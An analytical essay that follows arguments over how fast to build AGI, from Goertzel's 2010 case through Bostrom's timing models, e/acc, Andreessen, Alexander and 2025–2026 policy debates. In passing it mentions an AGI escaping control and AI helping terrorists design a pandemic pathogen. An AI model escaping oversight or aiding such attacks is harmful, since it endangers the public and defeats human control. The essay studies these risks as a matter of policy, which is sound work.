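In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more, and 2% a year after that. If the risk at the start is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. If it is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the fast progress is over.

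Bostrom also asked what developers should do if they could skip the first five years. If the risk is 20%, he recommends skipping all five and then pausing for 1.3 years, because a year with the finished system improves safety more than a year without it. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 95%, there is no reason to hurry in his model.

A fixed pause is a crude rule because tests during it might show that the system is safer or more dangerous than expected. When Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to his model, the best plan was to launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%.

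The advice to hurry depends on the rates in these scenarios, which are only illustrative. If research on a finished system were no faster than research on its predecessors, there would be no special reason to wait until the system is finished before pausing. Bostrom did not use the models to recommend a policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways.

### Why this does not establish premise 5

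Bostrom wrote in a preface that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had left that for future work, which "might never get done". Premise 5 is a claim about how timing affects existential risk, so his results neither support it nor count against it.

The two standpoints can give very different answers to the same case. If AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by about a tenth of its current level each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, Binder's formula implies that someone who wants to give humanity the best chance of survival should wait about 30 years, until the risk is down to 1%. Bostrom's formula implies that an average person who wants the longest life should wait eight months and accept a 19% risk.

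Goertzel and Bostrom also have different reasons for haste. Goertzel's main argument depends on other threats to humanity, such as engineered pathogens. If those threats vanished, the recommendations from Bostrom's timing model would barely change, because people would still grow old. A cure for ageing would remove most of Bostrom's reason to hurry, but engineered pathogens would be as dangerous as before.

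### Objections to counting only existing people

The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected to its "single-minded focus on people alive today". He also thought the paper gave Bostrom a way to disown its conclusions. If a critic called the policy reckless, Bostrom could answer that he had only worked out what one moral view implied. Häggström thought a researcher should take responsibility for which question he answers first.

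On LessWrong, where Bostrom had posted the paper, the user habryka called the person-affecting view sociopathic and compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. Habryka argued that if earlier generations had followed this view, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible morality and was therefore worth examining separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever be born. Another reader supported him with evidence about ordinary people, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

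But habryka pointed out that people can give future generations less weight without ignoring them entirely. Another reader calculated the effect if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch would then be 11 years away instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch in Bostrom's basic table came at least four years later under this assumption.

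Bostrom's basic model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, because a footnote allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population killed. A reader pointed out that nearly everyone would reject killing 97 people in 100 to give the other three very long lives, even though those three could at least have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model showed only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to advance.

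That last distinction also matters for Goertzel's slogan. One reader denied that slowing medical progress harms anyone, since the disease kills the patient and the delay only withholds a benefit. Another answered that a government that forcibly blocks a cure is like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. This comparison leaves out the risk that AGI, unlike the operation, might kill everyone.

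### Consent

Jan Kulveit, another LessWrong commenter, thought the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes, since surgeons ask before they operate. He argued that in Bostrom's models, a planner who adds up years of life decides for everyone without counting their other preferences, such as wanting the world not to end or wanting to live in a world they understand.

Häggström made consent his main ethical demand. He accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thought that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority before building superintelligence. He doubted that they would get it, because he guessed that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life.

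Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks is still useful to a patient who makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This fairly answers the charge that his paper assumes a planner. It does not answer Häggström's demand, because launching AGI would be like also operating on people who had refused the operation. Kulveit predicted that others would quote the paper as supporting acceleration in general and ignore its limits, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

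### Doubts about the extra years

Several readers questioned the 1,400-year lifespan. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high risk. He said that in his fuller models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, even a lifespan of a billion years would not make an immediate launch best in every reasonable case.

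One reader suggested that only billionaires might get the extra years. By the simple test, if a tenth of humanity lived 1,400 years and everyone else lived as before, average life expectancy would rise as long as the risk stayed below about 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would be 25%, and the other ninety-nine would have no reason to accept any risk. Another reader thought that the model left out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else for ever.

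Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. Bostrom found that if death rates fell before its launch, the best pause could become much longer. In his example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They could then spend 50 years making AGI safer with less risk of death than they now face in ten years. One reader complained that Bostrom calculated the effect of such a breakthrough without estimating its probability, even though he called it a reason for delays of decades.

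Others proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay may still have a chance of a longer life, and its failure would cause no additional deaths. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He expected longevity medicine to be easier to spread, though progress had been slow. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would probably favour developing AI much more slowly.

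## How accelerationists reused the argument

Goertzel argued for hurrying because AGI might protect humanity from other technologies and might cure people who would otherwise die. Since 2022, people calling for faster AI have mostly cited the second reason, along with economic growth and rivalry with China. The first reason, which weighs AGI's risk against other catastrophes, now appears mainly in Goertzel's later work and in an essay by a blogger who does not want faster AI.

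### Goertzel's case against Bostrom

Goertzel made the comparison most fully in his 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom had said too little about the dangers of other technologies, and too little about AGI's potential to protect people from them. (Bostrom did prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, so the complaint is mostly about emphasis.)

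By then, Goertzel was more worried about biology than about nanotechnology in the near term. A molecular assembler would need new hardware, and others would probably notice someone building it. Synthetic biology equipment was already spreading openly, and he would not have been "tremendously shocked" if an obscure laboratory had produced an unusually robust pathogen within a year. Wind, rain and sunlight had so far limited biological weapons by breaking up or dispersing the toxins, but he thought better biology might overcome this. He considered it unwise to assume that defences would keep ahead, though he did not claim they would fail.

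Goertzel also came closer to stating premise 5 than he had in 2010. He wrote that AGI's existential risk "may be more than balanced" by its ability to help avoid human-made disasters in the coming decades or century. He thought Bostrom wanted to slow AGI down because Bostrom gave a high estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone and a low estimate of the dangers it might prevent. Goertzel's estimates were the opposite. He gave no figures and admitted that such estimates were hard to debate, so he identified what the disagreement depended on but gave Bostrom no reason to change his mind.

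Goertzel also distinguished his personal reason for haste from humanity's. He wrote that getting a good superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2300 would make a great difference to him, because he would probably still be alive in 2030. For humanity as a whole, a delay of a few centuries might matter little unless humanity needed AGI's help to survive that long.

The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel replied that stopping all of them would take a global police state, which would probably fail anyway. He also doubted the value of stopping only AGI, since each technology can be used to defend against the others. That is a reason to want AGI if it would protect people more than it endangered them, but Bostrom doubted that it would.

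In public lectures, Goertzel imagined a caveman warning his friends that farming might kill everybody. Goertzel said the caveman might have been right that it was possible, but humanity had not got where it was by being cautious. The analogy is imperfect because hunters elsewhere would have carried on if the first farmers had starved, whereas an AGI that escaped control might leave nobody to try again.

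### The founding texts of effective accelerationism

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a tweet of May 2022 by a user calling himself Beff Jezos. He was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the philosophy behind the movement. Their argument has roughly four steps:

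1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this.
3. Competing firms adapt better than central planners, because a population with more variety evolves faster.
4. People should therefore speed this process up and resist regulations that reduce variety.

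A reader objected to deriving ethics from physics. He imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. Even if nature favours some outcome, people can have good reasons to prevent it.

The physics also applies to the dangers Goertzel wanted AGI to prevent. An engineered virus, for example, is very good at turning its surroundings into copies of itself. Jezos and bayeslord expected higher intelligence to win in the long run, but a pathogen can do irreparable harm in a few months.

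The accelerationists came closest to Goertzel's argument when they called keeping civilisation in a static equilibrium "a recipe for catastrophic failure". But they did not name the catastrophe, estimate its probability, or explain how AGI would prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model gives a much better reason to fear stagnation, though it concerns technological growth in general.

Jezos and bayeslord also defined success differently from Goertzel. They wanted intelligence to spread through the universe and had "no particular allegiance" to biological life, so they might count it as a success if machines replaced humans and settled the galaxy. In Goertzel's argument, human extinction is the worst outcome. So even if Jezos and bayeslord's reasoning were sound, it would not show that faster AI makes humans safer.

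There is little sign that the movement took anything from Goertzel. The notes credit the philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and do not mention Goertzel. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Jezos recalled that he and the other founders bonded over disliking effective altruists and AI safety.

The two do share some cultural background. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), the futurist Giulio Prisco said that e/acc gave him the same feeling as the Extropians of the 1990s. Yudkowsky had once argued for racing nanotechnology on the Extropians' mailing list, and Goertzel was on that list too. But the similar spirit Prisco described is not evidence that the e/acc founders had read Yudkowsky's or Goertzel's arguments.

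### Andreessen and the burden of proof

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the idea that an AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that machines have no evolved will to survive. He complained that people who feared this offered no testable hypothesis and resorted to saying that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen.

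Andreessen's claim that nobody had shown AGI to be dangerous is different from Goertzel's premise 1, that nobody can prove it safe. Premise 1 could be true even if AGI had a 30% chance of killing everyone. Andreessen's claim is a reason to build AGI quickly only if it is acceptable to treat a danger as small until somebody demonstrates it.

That rule, applied consistently, would also undermine Goertzel's case. Nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen would kill everyone either. If undemonstrated dangers are ignored, the background hazard falls to almost zero, and humanity no longer needs AGI to protect it. Goertzel had also accused the Singularity Institute of confusing possible dangers with likely ones, but he went on to weigh one uncertain danger against others.

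Andreessen kept a small part of premise 4. In response to the worry that criminals would misuse AI, he suggested using it for biological defence, cyber defence and catching terrorists, so he was mostly describing protection against dangers that AI itself increases. When he discussed the risk of going too slowly, he wrote that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. He did not mention pathogens or nuclear war there.

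Rivalry with China can support a conclusion about total risk, but only with further assumptions. Suppose an American company working carefully has a 70% chance of finishing before its Chinese rival and would build an AGI with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Working at full speed, it has a 90% chance of finishing first, but the risk from its AGI rises to 14%. If the Chinese AGI carries a risk *r*, the total risk is

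0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × *r* at the careful pace, and

0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × *r* at full speed.

Full speed is safer only if *r* is above 28%, twice the risk from the hurried American project. *r* might be that high, particularly if it includes the chance of a permanent dictatorship, which Andreessen feared. But he offered no such comparison, and the calculation favors his position by assuming that China would not speed up in response.

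In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cost lives and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". This is close to Goertzel's remark about killing his grandmother. Like Bostrom's 2026 models, his argument does not show that speed would lower the risk of extinction. Andreessen also listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. He cited vaccines as an example of technology solving pandemics, but did not consider whether the next vaccine would arrive in time.

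Andreessen's debt to e/acc is easy to document, because his manifesto ends with a list of people to read, in place of citations, that includes Jezos, bayeslord and Land. The list also includes Kurzweil, who had argued for friendly AI as a defence against nanobots, but not Goertzel. Andreessen did not say which of Kurzweil's ideas he had in mind.

### Scott Alexander's case against a permanent ban

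Scott Alexander made the old comparison again in the same month, in his essay *Pause for Thought*. He was reviewing a debate about pausing AI in which Nora Belrose had argued against a pause. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, far higher than most accelerationists would accept, but he also expected the future without AI to be short and grim.

He thought that if humanity never built AI, it would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology, or failing that, face economic stagnation, growing authoritarianism and falling birth rates. He put the chance that humanity would in that case be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50%. Genetic enhancement was the only other technology he could think of that might change these prospects, and he expected governments to ban it even more readily.

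On Alexander's figures, a permanent ban looks like a mistake, because humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding AI's dangers if it builds AI, but less than a 50% chance of avoiding other dangers if it doesn't. However, his bad futures include ending up in Venezuela's condition, which is not extinction and might be reversed. If only half of the bad futures were existential catastrophes, humanity would have about a 75% chance of avoiding one over the century under a ban. The ban would then be only slightly worse than building AI at a 20% risk, although its disadvantage would grow in later centuries.

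Alexander thought short, well-designed pauses could greatly improve the chance that AI goes well without adding much risk of social collapse, so he did not conclude that people should hurry. He put the chance of disaster from other dangers at 50% over a century, which is roughly 0.7% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI from his estimate of 20% to about 14% to break even. But he expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the first ten years should add much less risk, and a smaller cut would be enough.

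His views resemble Goertzel's, but he reached them independently. They show that premises 3 and 4 do not commit anyone to accelerationism, because a person can believe that humanity will eventually need AI to survive and still want to spend several years making it safer.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used the danger from pathogens differently in his November 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies, such as better air filtration, that protect people without giving anyone much power to attack. This is a version of Bostrom's differential technological development.

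### Goertzel after the arrival of ChatGPT

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Goertzel opposed it. He told AFP that May that there was no reason to treat large language models like dangerous superhuman AIs, because they could not become human-level AGIs. He compared banning them to banning the internet. If he was right about the models, the pause would have delayed useful products without delaying AGI much, so his objection does not rely on premise 2 or on the claim that AGI would protect against other technologies.

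Goertzel opposed provable safety as strongly as before. In November 2023 he published a manifesto for bringing about beneficial AGI "sooner rather than later". The following May he answered David Dalrymple's programme for guaranteed safe AI with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

By 2025, however, Yudkowsky was not asking for proof. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website answers no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* It says a literal proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Goertzel raised the same objection in 2010. Both sides now accept premise 1, so it no longer counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, and a critic has to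 show that waiting even for evidence short of proof is harmful.

Goertzel replied to the book on 1 October 2025 in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He said the reply reached largely the same conclusion as his essay on the Scary Idea, and he repeated his objections to the argument about random minds and to the leap from possible to near-certain doom.

He added that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are generally both smarter and more compassionate than reptiles. The comparison is weak support for trusting a superintelligence, because humans are the most intelligent mammals and have driven many other species to extinction, usually without hating them.

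A reader pointed out that Goertzel had wrongly accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares were objecting to AI built with anything like current techniques, and Goertzel thought those techniques were inadequate for AGI.

The reply's main omission is the comparison with other technologies. In the 2010 essay that IEET reprinted, Goertzel hoped AGI would help humanity survive the century. The "real dangers" he described in 2025 came largely from AGI itself. He feared that automation would destroy jobs in countries too poor to support the unemployed, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He also feared that frightening people about AGI would drive its development underground, to the least scrupulous builders. These are reasons to worry about how people build AGI, but they do not show that building it later would raise the risk.

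### Pressed for numbers

The comparison came up again when the podcaster Liron Shapira questioned Goertzel in a debate he published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel said he had become somewhat convinced that beneficial superintelligence might be the only way to stop humanity from annihilating itself. Without AGI, he said, the world would still face nanotechnology, advanced biological weapons and warlike leaders. He also wondered what human scientists might invent by 2040 with the help of AI short of AGI.

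Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom. Goertzel thought the question had no rational answer and offered π per cent, because π is "a very nice number". Shapira then suggested that even a dangerous AGI might be worth trying if humanity had an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 anyway, but that caution would make more sense if the chance were 10 per cent. Goertzel declined to choose, saying that a calculation would not change what he did with his life.

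Whether he was right depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the risk from AGI were π per cent, and the 80% or 10% were spread evenly over the years to 2100.

- At 80%, no ten-year delay could be worthwhile, because the delay would add far more risk than AGI carries.
- At 10%, a ten-year delay would have to remove about 1.4 percentage points of the AGI risk, or a little under half of it.

If AGI instead carried a 50% risk and the other dangers totaled 10%, a delay that removed less than one percentage point would be enough. Whether Goertzel's position is reasonable or badly mistaken therefore depends on which of the figures he refused to rule out are correct.

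Shapira next asked Goertzel whether he would double or halve the speed of all AI research. Goertzel first said he would hope for a better dial than one for all research, since a lot depended on who was building the AI. He then chose to double the speed, because he expected his own team to reach AGI first and thought it would still do so if everyone worked twice as fast. Any team that trusts itself could give the same reason. It is a reason for Goertzel to speed up only if his forecast of the race is correct, and it doesn't involve pathogens.

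He called himself "more d/acc than e/acc" and said some ways of accelerating AGI would be bad. He was especially worried about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments might use rival AGIs to fight each other. He expected human-level AGI by about 2029 and a significantly superhuman system within another six to twelve months. That would leave little time for the patient study of early AGIs he recommended in 2010, unless people slow down at that stage or the AGI itself is cautious about upgrading.

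His views on stable goals had also moved closer to the Institute's. In 2010 he strongly doubted that anyone could prove an AGI would stay close to its original goals, and in 2015 he thought people should stop aiming for such a proof. He now told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He had tried and failed to find a similar argument that a nasty one would become kind. If he is right on both points, it matters a great deal to get the first AGI's values right, as the Institute had long maintained.

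### Pathogens as the weak point of the plan

In 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies preserve the option of slowing or pausing development, with inspections to confirm that everyone had stopped. OpenAI proposed that the United States stay ahead and make sure defensive uses of AI advanced faster than offensive ones. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel rejected both as too simple.

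Goertzel argued that inspectors could enforce a pause only if AGI needed huge data centres. His Hyperon system is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world, with no central owner. If it led to AGI, inspectors would have no obvious site to visit. Goertzel treated this as a fact that policymakers would have to accept, although his own project would help make it true. Nobody has yet built an AGI this way, so it is too early to conclude that a pause must fail.

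Anyone can misuse a system that anyone can run. Goertzel hoped to limit this by making the network much more capable than any copy taken from it. The network's members would keep adding to a shared body of knowledge, so anyone who took a copy would have the code but not what the other members learned afterwards.

He admitted this might not be enough against engineered pathogens. An AGI a tenth as intelligent as the whole network might still help terrorists design a disease that killed most of humanity while they hid in a bunker. An attacker needs an advantage in only one field, and even the fastest response cannot undo the release of a virus. He thought secrecy would offer little better protection, because spies could steal a company's AGI too.

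This differs sharply from Goertzel's AI Nanny of 2011, which was meant to prevent such attacks through the kind of central control he now wants to avoid. Distributing AGI widely might make tyranny less likely, but it also makes it harder to stop a small group from using AGI to create a pathogen. That danger had given him a reason to want AGI quickly, and it became one of the hardest problems for his own version of AGI.

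He did keep the human standard that e/acc had dropped. Discussing a friend's view that a sufficiently worthy AI might rightly replace humanity, he said that he had mixed feelings as a philosopher, but that as a husband, father and grandfather he very much wanted the species to continue.

### The premises from text to text

The table compares these works with Goertzel's original case. "Resemblance" means that no citation or personal connection links the argument to his.

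| Text | 1. Proof is unattainable | 2. Demanding it delays AGI | 3. Other dangers grow | 4. AGI would reduce them | 5. Waiting adds more risk than it removes | Link to the 2010 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | Strong doubt | Nearly stated, but he expected no halt | Yes | A hope | Implied, without figures | Original |
| Goertzel, 2015 | Yes, and the wrong aim | Doubts that a halt is feasible | Yes | Yes | Nearly stated, without figures | Goertzel repeating himself |
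| Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | No | Regulation slows progress | No | No | Only a warning against stagnation | Resemblance |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Becomes "the danger is unproven" | Regulation slows progress | No | Partly, as defence against misuse | Replaced by rivalry with China | Resemblance (documented tie to e/acc) |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | No | Slowing AI delays its benefits | No | Partly, through medicine | Replaced by deaths during a delay | Resemblance (documented tie to e/acc) |
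| Alexander, 2023 | No | Considers a permanent ban instead | Yes | Yes | Yes for a permanent ban, no for a short pause | Resemblance |
| Goertzel, 2025 | Yes | Calls a halt next to impossible | No | No | Replaced by fear of careless builders | Goertzel repeating himself |
| Shapira's debate with Goertzel | Softened by his argument for stable values | Not part of his case | Yes | Yes | Suggested, but he refuses to give figures | Goertzel repeating himself |
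| Goertzel, 2026 | Accepts that no design is perfectly safe | Doubts that a pause is enforceable | Yes | Partly, with pathogens the hardest case | Replaced by a case for decentralised AGI | Goertzel repeating himself, with changes |

Only Alexander gave serious estimates of both the risk from AI and the risk without it, and he used them to oppose a permanent ban while defending short pauses.

### The politics of 2025 and 2026

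American politicians who oppose slowing down have mostly argued like Andreessen. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which presented AI as a race for global dominance.

The White House plan did discuss engineered pathogens, stating that AI could help cure diseases but could also help malicious people make new ones. It proposed a defence that does not need AGI, which was for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

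President Trump also opposed slowing AI development in September 2026, after the security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News and the Associated Press, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The day he made that vow, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Better controls might make AGI safer, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

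Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied one was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model. His example supports letting each company decide whether to delay its models, and it does not depend on any claim that humanity needs AGI soon for protection.

The most prominent call for slower progress came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom critics had recently called an accelerationist. Earlier in 2026 Häggström had applied that label to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* because Amodei insisted on pushing ahead despite describing many ways that AI could go terribly wrong. In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally.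 Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

Amodei's three proposals and the conditions in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence are all ways of managing the danger from AI. None of them involves estimating how much risk humanity would face from war or pathogens while AI advanced more slowly. Trump's and Zuckerberg's remarks also lack such an estimate, so the public argument over pace has largely left out the comparison that Goertzel's case depended on.

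Writers who do mention pathogens now often use them as an argument against fast AI development. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" treats using AI to help create pathogens as one of the most serious kinds of misuse.
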